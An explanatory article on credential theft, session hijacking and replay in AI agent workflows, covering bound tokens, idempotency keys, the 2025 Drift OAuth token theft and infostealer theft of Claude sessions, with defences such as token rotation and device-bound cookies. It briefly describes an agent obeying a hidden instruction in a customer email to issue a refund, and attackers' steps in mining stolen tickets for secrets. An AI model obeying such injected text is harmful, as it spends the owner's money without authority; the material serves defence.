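# Session hijacking and replay against AI agent workflows, and the defences: short-lived bound credentials and idempotent processing

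## How agents prove who they are, and what hijacking and replay mean

Session hijacking means taking over a login that someone else has completed. After a person or program identifies itself, the server issues a secret and treats each later request carrying that secret as coming from the same party. An attacker who copies the secret can use the session without knowing a password. Replay, a broader term, means presenting a valid credential, message or approval again, beyond the use it was issued for. Both were problems for web developers long before language models existed.

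AI agents give attackers more opportunities for both hijacking and replay. In an agent workflow, a language model carries out a task in several steps by calling outside software. Each tool call is a structured request from the model to a program that reads data or changes something. The changes, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file, are the call's side effects. The agent needs credentials to make these calls, and many credentials work for anyone who has a copy. The same damage can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent that sends a payment request and never receives the reply may send it again and pay twice.

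### An $80 refund

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. A customer reports a broken kettle through the shop's help desk, which an outside company hosts. The help desk starts the agent's workflow by sending it a webhook, an HTTP request that one service sends to another when an event happens. The agent uses an access token to read the customer's record from a database service. It works out that the shop owes the customer $80, saves its progress and asks an employee to approve the refund. The employee, who logged in to the shop's admin console that morning, clicks a button to approve it. The agent then resumes from where it stopped and calls a payment tool, which sends the money.

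An attacker could usefully copy at least seven things along the way.

| Item | Who issues it | Who checks it | What a copy is good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login cookie | The admin console, after the employee logs in | The admin console, on every request | Acting as the employee, approvals included |
| Access token | The authorization server that guards the database | The database service | Reading customer records until the token expires |
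| Refresh token | The same authorization server | The same authorization server | Obtaining new access tokens |
| Session identifier | The payment tool's server | The payment tool's server | Posing as the agent, if the server checks nothing else |
| Webhook secret | The help desk, when the shop sets up the webhook | The program that receives the agent's webhooks | Forging new events that start the agent |
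| Saved state | The program that runs the agent | The same program, when the workflow resumes | Resuming the same refund a second time |
| Approval | The admin console, on the employee's click | The program that runs the agent, or the payment tool | Getting two refunds out of one yes |

The cookie saves the employee from typing a password for every click. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the server to generate the session secret in direct response to a login, using an approved random source, and to make it at least 64 bits long. This makes the secret hard to guess but does not prevent copying. The guidelines accept cookies as short-term secrets for the length of a session but do not count them as authenticators. A cookie is evidence of an earlier login and does not identify who is sending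 it now.

The two tokens come from OAuth, the standard by which people let an application act for them at another service without giving it their password. When the shop's manager approved the agent's connection to the customer database, the agent's software received a grant and exchanged it at an authorization server for an access token, which it now presents to the database service with each request. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using such tokens, includes a sample reply from the authorization server that contains an access token valid for 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. The software sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, when it needs a new access token. Both tokens can remain valid long after the user has left, so NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present. The arrangement is meant to let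 the refund agent keep working when the manager is not there.

The agent calls the payment tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to reach outside tools and data sources. In protocol versions up to November 2025, an MCP server could assign a session identifier to link a series of requests. The current edition of MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes a protocol with no sessions of its own. A server that needs to keep state between requests now issues a handle, such as a workflow ID, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument of a tool call. An attacker can copy either a session identifier or a handle, and the document forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication.

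### Bearer credentials, bound credentials and signatures

A bearer credential is a cookie, token or key that works for anyone who holds a copy. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". Ordinary API keys, the long passwords that programs send to web services, have the same property. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that, with a static key, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program or a call that an attacker injected.

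A bound credential works only together with something else, such as a private key, a device, a user or a particular request. *RFC 9700* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025), which sets out best practice for OAuth, recommends binding access tokens to their sender, who must then demonstrate knowledge of a secret before the server accepts the token. If the secret is a private key, the sender provides a proof of possession, which is a fresh signature that only the key's holder could have made. The key is never sent, so a thief who reads the traffic or the logs gets the token but can't use it.

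Servers can verify messages with an HMAC or a public-key signature. The help desk's webhook carries an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a shared secret. The sender computes t = HMAC(k, m) from the secret k and the message m, then sends m and t together. The receiver, who also knows k, repeats the computation and accepts the message if the result equals t. Someone who changes "$80" to "$800" without knowing k cannot produce the matching code. A public-key signature is made with a private key, and anybody can verify it with the matching public key. A signature is better evidence in a dispute over who wrote a message, because only the holder of the private key could have signed it, while either holder of an HMAC secret could have computed the code.

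Neither tool prevents replay. The same k and m always give the same t, so a copied pair will pass the check again later. NIST's *Glossary* lists replay protection among the things a digital signature does not provide. To prevent replay, the sender has to include a value that changes with every message, and the receiver has to detect repeats. The sender can use a nonce, a value meant to be accepted only once. A nonce must never repeat under the same key, but NIST does not require it to be unpredictable, so it can be a counter. If an attacker might prepare answers in advance, the server can instead send a random challenge for the client to sign, so that a signature on an earlier challenge fails the check.

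### Doing something once

An action is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. The request "set the refund on order 1182 to $80" is idempotent, but "send this customer $80" is not, because each repeat pays the customer again. An idempotency key makes the second kind of request safe to repeat. The client attaches an identifier for the intended refund, and if the payment service has already handled that identifier, it returns the earlier result without paying again.

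This is needed because a sender that gets a network error cannot know whether the error came before or after the write went through. The documentation of Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, describes this problem. If the sender gives up, the result is at-most-once processing, where no refund happens twice but some never happen. If it resends until a reply arrives, the result is at-least-once processing, where every refund happens but some happen more than once. Most people want exactly-once processing, where every refund happens once.

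The receiving program faces the same choice when it marks a message as done either before or after acting on it. If it marks the message first and crashes before acting, it loses the message. If it acts first and crashes before marking the message, its replacement acts again. Kafka achieves exactly-once processing within its own system by giving each sender an ID and numbering its messages, so that it can discard duplicates, and by saving a reader's position and output in a single transaction. According to Apache Kafka's documentation, exactly-once delivery to outside systems generally requires the destination's cooperation. For example, if a payment provider neither recognises repeated requests nor lets the agent look up past payments, the agent cannot guarantee exactly one refund.

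### Three failures that get past authentication

Authentication confirms that a request carries proof tied to a known account. The $80 refund can go wrong in three ways even if every such check succeeds.

The simplest attack is theft. Someone finds the agent's access token in a log file and uses it to read the shop's customer records from another computer, much as thieves did in 2025 with tokens from the Drift chat agent. The token is genuine and has not expired, so the database accepts it. When the stolen item is a session secret, this is called session hijacking. Definitions vary slightly. NIST's involves an attacker who gets between two parties after a successful login, while an older edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the kind agents mostly face, in which someone obtains a client's session ID and uses it to impersonate that client.

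Replaying a message requires less than hijacking a session, because the attacker needs only a copy of a valid message. An attacker could record the help desk's webhook, including its valid HMAC, and send it again the next day. Without the secret, the attacker cannot change the message, but the HMAC still matches, so the receiver starts the agent a second time. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes this threat for messages between agents, where an attacker captures, delays or resends messages that were once valid and so causes repeated actions or unintended changes of state. NIST's definition is narrower, since it requires the attacker to masquerade as one of the parties. The wider definition is more useful for workflows, because the attacker profits from a second refund whether or not anyone mistakes them for the help desk.

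Honest repetition involves no attacker. The payment tool sends $80, the reply is lost, and the agent calls the tool again, so the customer receives $160 instead of $80. This happens even though the right agent made both calls, with a valid token and an approval on file.

Jones and Hardt define token replay as an attempt to use a token that has already been used with the same server. That can cover a thief using a stolen token, but it also covers the legitimate client, because access tokens are meant to be used many times. A server therefore cannot treat the second use of a bearer token as a sign of theft. It can treat a repeated webhook or approval as a sign of theft, because each should count only once, though the cause may be an innocent retry.

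### Four questions about any request

A server can be designed to check who is presenting each request, what the request is for, when it expires, and how many times it has already been presented.

A bearer token identifies its user only as someone who has a copy. Proof of possession narrows this to whoever controls the private key, but it may not show whether the agent or its owner is acting. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes hardware-bound credentials for agents, lists this missing attribution among four classes of failure found in documented incidents. An HMAC on a webhook shows that a holder of the secret wrote the message, but not who delivered it.

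"For what" covers the service and the action. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise limiting an access token to one server, or a small set, and to particular resources and actions there, and having the server check these limits on every request. The shop's database token should fail at the payment tool, and an approval for $80 to one customer should fail for $800 or for another customer. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that proof of possession does not prove that the model selected a tool for an authorised purpose. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund and the agent obeys it, a token that permits refunds will still work.

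Jones and Hardt recommend bearer tokens that last an hour or less. They claim only that this reduces the impact of a leak, and they are right not to claim more, because a program can download a customer table in minutes and a thief who also holds the refresh token can use it to get new access tokens. For applications that cannot keep a secret, Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require either binding the refresh token to its sender or replacing it at every use.

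Of the four questions, only "how many times already" requires the server to keep a record, which consists of the nonces or idempotency keys it has seen. The server must keep each entry for at least as long as it would still accept the message, so designers tend to pair duplicate detection with an expiry time. This check is also the only one that catches a legitimate agent repeating its own request, because the agent's second refund request has the right sender, the right purpose and a valid date.

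### Why agents are harder to protect than web clients

According to *AI Identity* (2026), the dominant standards for delegated access assume conditions like those of a person using a website, who is usually present when something happens. Agents violate these assumptions by acting long after any human interaction and by chaining calls across several services in a single task. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged then tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a broad, permanent API key. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes splitting the authority into two delegations. The owner grants a long-lived standing delegation that cannot act on anything directly, and the software uses it to create a short-lived task delegation for each run. A copied task delegation soon expires, so the main thing to protect is the system that creates new ones.

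Agents also connect to many services, and most of those connections use cruder methods than OAuth, so they lack the OAuth safeguards above. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

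A credential can also end up in many places. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user pastes a key into a chat. Conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages can each retain a copy, and a long-lived key taken from any of them works outside the original agent and session.

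Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured credential leaks in skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched them for secrets and ran suspicious ones in a sandbox with dummy credentials. They found that 520, about 3%, exposed credentials. The true number is probably higher, because the search dropped every skill that contained none of its known keywords. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints back into the model's context, where a later question can retrieve it. Agents may also post credentials publicly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, though a string that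 looks like a key may not be a live one.

One remedy is to keep the secret away from the model. Kenney and colleagues built a vault at their own company in which the model names a connection and a trusted component adds the credential to the outgoing request, only for the address configured for that connection. All 16 of their security probes had the intended result. In one, a call to GitHub succeeded although the researchers could find no key in the agent's environment. The test was small, and they were testing their own product. They also acknowledge that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive operation. The vault would make credentials harder to steal, but it would not prevent the double refund.

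The double refund is harder to prevent with an agent because a model may choose the retry. In an ordinary client, code resends the same request, with the same idempotency key if the developer was careful. A model instead reads the error message and decides what to do next. It may write a new tool call with a fresh identifier or a reworded note, and a payment service that compares identifiers will treat the call as a new refund. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents duplicate actions after a lost reply. An idempotency key protects the shop only if it stays the same across those attempts, which is a good reason for the software around the model to assign it when the employee approves the refund, before the first call.

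## The 2025 theft of OAuth tokens from the Drift chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies, mostly their sales teams, use to talk to visitors on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records and support tickets. In August 2025 thieves used the OAuth tokens behind these connections to copy data out of companies' Salesforce accounts. They had taken the tokens by breaking into Salesloft's systems, without needing to trick the language model, and Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine.

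### How the thieves got the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to the findings on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion dated back to 22 March 2025. From March to June the intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The intruder used personal access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, to search for further secrets, download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered the Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

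Some of the path remains unclear. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Salesloft had not explained in September 2025 how the intruder got into GitHub, or from there into AWS. TechRadar reported that the thieves say they scanned the source code with a secret-hunting tool called TruffleHog and found the Drift tokens there. Mandiant's version deserves more weight because its staff examined the systems. The two versions could be partly compatible if a secret in the code gave access to the AWS environment.

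### Ten days in August

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, dates the use of the tokens from 8 August, or possibly earlier, to at least 18 August. The thieves first counted the records in four Salesforce tables: accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Later, they used one query to list the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and another to request up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the exported data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Afterwards they deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained.

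Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline of the attack on it (Cloudflare, 2025). The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the types of record in it. Over the next two days they studied how the company handled support cases and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 16 August they counted the cases. The next morning they logged in from a new IP address, ran a bulk export from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, and deleted the job 24 seconds later.

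Support tickets are a good place to look for credentials because customers paste them in when asking for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, later added some Slack integrations to the list. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that the company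 disabled the Drift connection on 27 August and all other Salesloft integrations a day later. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

The usual figure of 700 victims comes from Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen put the number at "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Later accounts, including FINRA's, dropped the word "potentially", but some of the organisations that the thieves targeted lost nothing. Larsen's figure is therefore best read as a count of organisations that the thieves could have reached. Salesforce spoke only of a "small number of customers", nearly 40 companies had come forward by September, and the thieves claimed 760.

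### Why a new password would not have helped

To connect Drift, a customer's administrator logs in to Salesforce with a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, and approves the access Drift requests. Drift's tokens, like the refund agent's, then work without the administrator, so Salesforce does not require the password or phone code again.

A thief with the token can skip the login, and with it multi-factor authentication. Changing the administrator's password doesn't stop the thief either, unless the service also cancels existing tokens when a password changes. btw.media points out in an analysis of the theft that the controls that matter after approval are the token's permissions, storage, lifetime and revocation.

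### What a one-hour token would have changed

If Drift's access tokens had lasted one hour, a thief who copied one could have used it for at most an hour, and for half an hour on average if the theft came at a random point in the token's life. A thief with a working refresh token could have obtained a new access token every hour, or 240 times in ten days.

Cloudflare's timeline shows seven bursts of activity in its Salesforce account, each shorter than five minutes, so the thieves would have needed only seven one-hour tokens. The export took 202 seconds, well within an hour. A short lifetime without renewal would have kept the thieves from coming back over four and a half days, but it would not have stopped a script that did everything in one visit. Okta, another target, thinks the thieves used such a script.

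A refresh token alone may not be enough to get a new access token. Under OAuth, an application that runs on a company's servers normally has its own client secret and must present it with each refresh, but it does not need the secret to use an access token. Salesforce lets an application's developer turn off the requirement to present the secret when refreshing.

The public statements do not show whether the thieves needed Drift's client secret or had it. Mandiant found that they had copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, where developers often keep client secrets. Salesloft later replaced all the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected tokens, but that would have been a sensible precaution whether or not the thieves had the client secret. Cloudflare's timeline shows only that the thieves' access lasted for days. They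 could have had long-lived access tokens, refreshed short-lived ones, or kept copying new ones from Drift's storage.

The client secret probably gave little protection. Drift would have needed both the secret and the refresh tokens to keep its connections running, so an intruder who had reached one was probably close to getting the other.

### Refresh tokens that work only once

With refresh-token rotation, the authorization server replaces the refresh token every time the application uses it. With reuse detection, the server also keeps a record of old tokens and treats a second use of one as a sign of theft. Suppose Drift holds refresh token R1 and a thief has copied it.

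1. The thief sends R1 first. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2, and marks R1 as used.
2. Drift's access token runs out, so Drift sends R1 too.
3. The server finds that someone has already used R1. It cannot tell which of the two senders is the thief, so it cancels R2 and any other refresh token that descends from the same approval.
4. Neither party can refresh any more. The thief can still use the access token from the first step until it expires, unless the server cancels that as well. The customer's administrator has to approve Drift again.

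If Drift refreshes first, the thief's attempt with R1 is detected as reuse. The thief gets no new token, but Drift still loses its connection.

This could have made a large difference at Cloudflare. If the thieves had refreshed a token on the evening of 12 August and Drift had been refreshing hourly, the server would have cut both off by about midnight, more than four days before the export. The alarm would have come too late for the first victims of a script that finished in minutes. But hundreds of Drift connections failing within about an hour would still have given Salesloft a reason to investigate well before its first alert on 19 August.

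Rotation doesn't help if the thief copies only access tokens, since the thief then never refreshes. It also depends on the legitimate application continuing to refresh its token. If the application has stopped, a thief can exchange R1 for R2, R2 for R3 and so on, and nobody else will present a used token that would reveal the theft. Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked in August.

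The server can also raise a false alarm when a reply gets lost. Suppose Drift sends R1, and the server marks it as used and sends back R2, but the connection drops before R2 arrives. Drift still has only R1, so it sends R1 again, and the server cancels everything. The kettle customer's double refund also began with a lost reply, but here the server mistakes a legitimate retry for an attack. Two of an application's own servers can cause the same false alarm by refreshing at the same moment.

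Some authorization servers accept the old token again for a few seconds, which covers most retries but also lets a thief use the token during that time. A server can instead keep the old token valid until the application first uses its new access token, which shows that the reply arrived. If the server mistakes a retry for theft, an unattended integration stays broken until an administrator notices and approves it again.

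### Which other defences would have worked

The best evidence is for network restrictions. Okta, which sells login software, used Drift and had configured its Salesforce account to accept Drift's token only from certain network addresses. The thieves tried the token from other addresses, in a short burst, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Other customers could have done the same, since Salesloft had published Drift's addresses before the attack and Salesforce supports such limits, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). Few companies do this, because it means identifying and testing the right addresses with every supplier. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that this can take days or weeks.

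The attack traffic Google listed came from rented servers and from exit points of Tor, an anonymising network. If every customer had accepted requests only from approved addresses, as Okta did, most of the thefts would probably have failed. But the intruder had also been inside Drift's AWS environment, and requests from there might have come from an approved address. Bradbury would go further and bind each token to a private key, so that a copy would not work on the thief's machine.

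Tighter limits on scope, meaning the data and actions a token covers, would have reduced the loss. In Google Workspace, the thieves could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically set up to work with Drift. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, yet the stolen credential could export the text of its support cases in bulk. A token that could create cases but not read old ones would have prevented this. That limit would have removed a feature for any customers who wanted the agent to look up earlier cases.

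At Cloudflare, the first login from an unfamiliar address came more than four days before the export, so anomaly detection had time to work. Some of the thieves' software identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", but a thief can easily change such a name, so the address and the size of an export are better signals. These are still imperfect. In July 2026, Microsoft wrote that the activity in this kind of theft often looked just like legitimate use, because the thieves were working through applications that customers had approved.

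Google said the attacks stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, but that was twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens and three days after the attackers exported Cloudflare's data. Zscaler heard from Salesforce a week after the theft had ended. It revoked its token at once, though its security chief, Sam Curry, said this "didn't really matter by that point". Zscaler had planned to retire the token at the end of August. If it had done so in July, when it stopped using Drift, it would have lost no data through that token.

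The first revocation was also too narrow, because it covered only Salesforce. The Drift Email tokens stayed valid until Google revoked them about eight days later. Revoking Drift's tokens left the passwords and keys in the stolen tickets usable until their owners replaced them.

### Gainsight and Klue

Three months later Salesforce noticed odd requests made with tokens belonging to Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Early coverage, such as TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*, linked this to the Drift theft, but the age of the tokens makes that doubtful. According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, someone claiming to be behind the attack emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, the newest from August 2023 and the oldest from October 2017. The thieves had tested about 250 of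 them on 22 October 2025 and used the working ones from 16 to 19 November, when Salesforce revoked them all.

Investigators never found the source of the leak because Gainsight's logs went back only a year. Gainsight blames the use of tokens that could stay valid indefinitely, which it says is common because frequent expiry breaks integrations. It has since introduced access tokens that it renews every few hours, single-use refresh tokens and address restrictions. Single-use refresh tokens would have made most of the old file useless, because any integration still in use would have replaced its token within hours of the leak.

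The June 2026 theft from Klue, a market intelligence company, was more like the Drift case. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* describes an intruder who used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code to Klue's integration service. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. According to findings from the security firm Huntress, cited by Datadog Security Labs, the intruder had got in through a credential that Klue created for a prototype and never removed. The tokens covered Salesforce, HubSpot, Google Drive, Slack and several other services, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*.

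The response was much faster this time. Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue says it replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog Security Labs, however, dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. The thieves had already taken data, and extortion emails began to arrive on 16 June. Salesforce's warning was about activity from Klue's own integration service. If the thieves sent their requests from there, an address restriction like Okta's would not have stopped them.

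## Stolen Claude login sessions and cookies tied to a device

The thieves in the Drift and Klue cases broke into a supplier and took many customers' tokens at once. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, warned of criminals who copied login cookies from customers' own computers. They used infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for passwords, cookies and other credentials and send them to the attacker.

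### What Anthropic found

Anthropic emailed affected users in the last week of August to say that someone was stealing their login sessions with common infostealers and using the sessions to "consume their usage", meaning the work that a subscription pays for. Anthropic named Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. It said it had no reason to think the malware came through Claude. One recipient, who had downloaded a pirated game, posted the email on Reddit, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reprints most of it.

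The malware may have copied the cookies long before anyone used them. Anthropic thought some infections were old, and that a criminal had "now started picking the Claude sessions out" of a larger collection of stolen data. That would fit the account of Varonis, a data security company, which says most infostealer operators don't use the stolen data themselves. Affiliates spread the malware, and marketplaces sell the data in bulk to buyers seeking access to particular services.

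Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one such haul, which a seller gave away on Telegram on 2 August to attract subscribers. It covered 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines (about 7%), and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. Fewer than 164 may have worked, since a token can stop working early if its owner logs out. Okta also concluded that most of the machines held tokens for AI services, but that depends on counting Google logins, which also give access to Gmail and Google's other services.

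A thief with a stolen Claude session could use up the victim's monthly allowance and any prepaid credits for extra usage, then trigger further purchases if automatic top-ups are on, as Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) points out. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* describes services that pool stolen credentials and resell AI access far below the retail price. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved cards and refunded unauthorised charges.

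Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in England, noticed a similar drain. The share of the allowance used rose from 45% to 55% even after De Swardt switched off everything connected to Claude. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), Anthropic told De Swardt that someone had used a compromised session key to create unauthorised OAuth tokens for Claude Code, its programming agent. An outside service had probably used the account to process other people's work, according to Сизов's *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

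Anthropic could not determine how that service gained access. The evidence fitted either a theft or a connection De Swardt had made to an outside service, and De Swardt denied any compromise. The case is therefore poor evidence about infostealers, but better evidence that one session can produce new credentials, which the owner then has to find and cancel separately.

### Why the cookie was enough

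A thief who loads a stolen Claude cookie into another browser skips the login and its two-factor authentication, as with the Drift tokens. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) therefore describes session theft as the new credential theft.

Okta describes "anti-detect" browsers that let thieves paste in stolen session data and choose a proxy, a computer that relays their traffic. A thief who chooses a proxy near the victim can avoid setting off an alarm that detects one user in two distant countries within an hour.

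Signing the victim out cancels the session on the server, so every copy of the cookie stops working. But if the malware is still on the computer, it can steal the new cookie at the next login. Anthropic therefore told victims to remove the malware first, then change the password on the email account they use for Claude and turn on two-factor authentication there. The email account matters because Claude users log in through Google or an emailed link.

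### Email, files and calendars behind the session

Claude can also work with a user's mailbox, calendar and files through connectors, Anthropic's name for MCP connections to outside services. To set one up, the user logs in to a service such as Google and approves the access Claude requests. Anthropic's servers then hold a token for that account and use it whenever the user's request requires it.

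A thief with the Claude cookie can use that token without copying it. The thief can type "find every message that mentions a password", and Claude will use the token to fetch the mail. Google receives an ordinary request from Anthropic's servers, with no new login and no unfamiliar IP address. An IP address restriction at Google, like the one that protected Okta in the Drift case, would let the request through, so the restriction would have to apply to the Claude session instead. If Claude asks for confirmation before sending an email or deleting a file, the thief can click yes.

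The thief's reach depends on the permissions the user approved and on the user's own rights. According to the security blog ad-cloud-sec, the Microsoft 365 connector can do only what both allow. For an ordinary employee, this means roughly their own mailbox and files. An administrator's rights extend much further, so the same connector can expose much more if an administrator's account is hijacked.

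VentureBeat published an analysis of this risk on 2 September. According to its summary, reprinted in Despertar Matinal's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026), some of the hijacked accounts had standing access to corporate Gmail and Drive. The thieves could therefore have reached corporate mail and files, but this doesn't establish that they read anyone's mail. Anthropic's notice mentions only consumed usage, and Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thieves entered or what they did there.

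A Google Workspace administrator can block an outside application or remove its access to one user's account, so VentureBeat's description of the connections as grants that "no IT admin can revoke" is probably too strong for Google accounts that an employer manages. But the administrator has to know the connection exists. Bold Security's *Account confusion risk in Claude Connectors allows corporate data exfiltration* explains that a company's administrator chooses which connectors its Claude users may have, but that security teams rarely see the connections or the data passing through them. If an employee connects a work mailbox to a personal Claude account, the employer can cut off access to the mailbox but can't sign the thief out of Claude.

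Cancelling one kind of access can leave the others working:

| Access | Who can cancel it | What may still work afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude login session | The user, in Claude's account settings, or Anthropic | Claude Code tokens, and the connectors at the next login |
| Claude Code token | The user, in a separate Claude Code setting, or Anthropic | The login session and the connectors |
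| Connection to Gmail or Drive | The user, in Claude or at Google, or the employer's Google administrator | The login session, with its chats and paid usage |

Users can check for intruders, but not very reliably. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* describes a page that lists each session's browser, approximate location and time of last use. A thief with a copied cookie is using the victim's own session, so the page may show no extra entry, and a proxy near the victim would make the location look normal.

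Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions* gives separate instructions for removing Claude Code tokens. In *Session hijacked bank account drained*, cyborghound says these tokens still worked three to four days after a user had logged out of every session. Anthropic has not confirmed this claim, which comes from a single user. But Anthropic revoked both the sessions and the Claude Code tokens in De Swardt's account, and anyone cleaning up after a theft should do the same.

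### How a device-bound session works

Shortening the life of cookies alone would not have solved the problem. Most of the signed login tokens in Okta's sample lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but malware can also steal refresh tokens. Encrypting the browser's stored data has had limited success too, because infostealer developers quickly found ways around the encryption Google introduced in 2024.

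Google engineer Daniel Rubery has explained that cookies are hard to protect on desktop operating systems because malware can generally read anything the browser can read, and the browser has to read its cookies to send them. The browser can use a private key without reading it, by passing a message to protected hardware and getting back a signature.

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC), which Google designed, use this difference. Rubery's guide *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* and a help page from Report URI, a web security company, describe a four-step process.

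1. The user logs in as usual, and the site asks the browser to start a bound session. The browser has the computer's protected hardware create a key pair. On Windows this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on a Mac it is the Secure Enclave. The hardware keeps the private key and never releases it.
2. The browser registers with the site by sending the public key and a signature made with the private key. The site stores the public key in its record of the session.
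3. The site issues a cookie that lasts, for example, ten minutes. The browser sends it with each request in the normal way, without a signature.
4. When the cookie expires, the browser asks for another. The site sends a random challenge, the hardware signs it, and the site checks the signature with the stored public key. If the signature is valid, the site issues a new short-lived cookie.

The cookie is still a bearer credential. The key protects only its renewal, just as an OAuth server might bind a refresh token to its sender. APIs can demand a fresh proof with every request, but that would be a heavy load for a TPM. Birgisson and Monsen (2023) describe protected key storage as limited and slow in *Device-Bound Session Credentials*, their slides introducing the design. With ten-minute cookies, an eight-hour working day needs only about 48 signatures, however many pages the user opens.

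The technology is available but not yet widespread. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, announced an early version in 2025 in *First Public Working Draft*. The specification, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, is still a draft, and all three of its editors work for Google. Chrome gained support on Windows in spring 2026. Google's announcement, Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives the version as Chrome 145, but another Google page, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), gives Chrome 146. A gradual rollout may explain the difference. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reports that Google introduced the feature gradually on macOS, starting with Chrome 147.

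According to Report URI's undated help page, no other browser has shipped DBSC. For DBSC to work, the website must also support it, and Okta still considers it "early days" for website adoption. The Claude cookies in the August campaign evidently lacked this protection, since thieves could use them on other machines long after copying them.

### A ten-minute cookie stolen at minute four

Suppose Claude's site did use DBSC, with cookies that last ten minutes, and malware copied one four minutes after the site issued it.

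| Minute | On the victim's computer | On the thief's computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The browser receives cookie A | Nothing |
| 4 | Malware copies cookie A and sends it out | The thief loads cookie A and enters the account |
| 4 to 10 | The user notices nothing | The thief can read chats, spend the allowance and query connected mail |
| 10 | Cookie A expires, the hardware signs a challenge and the browser receives cookie B | Cookie A stops working, and the thief cannot sign the challenge |
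| After 10 | The browser renews its cookie when needed | The thief has no access without a newer cookie or another credential |

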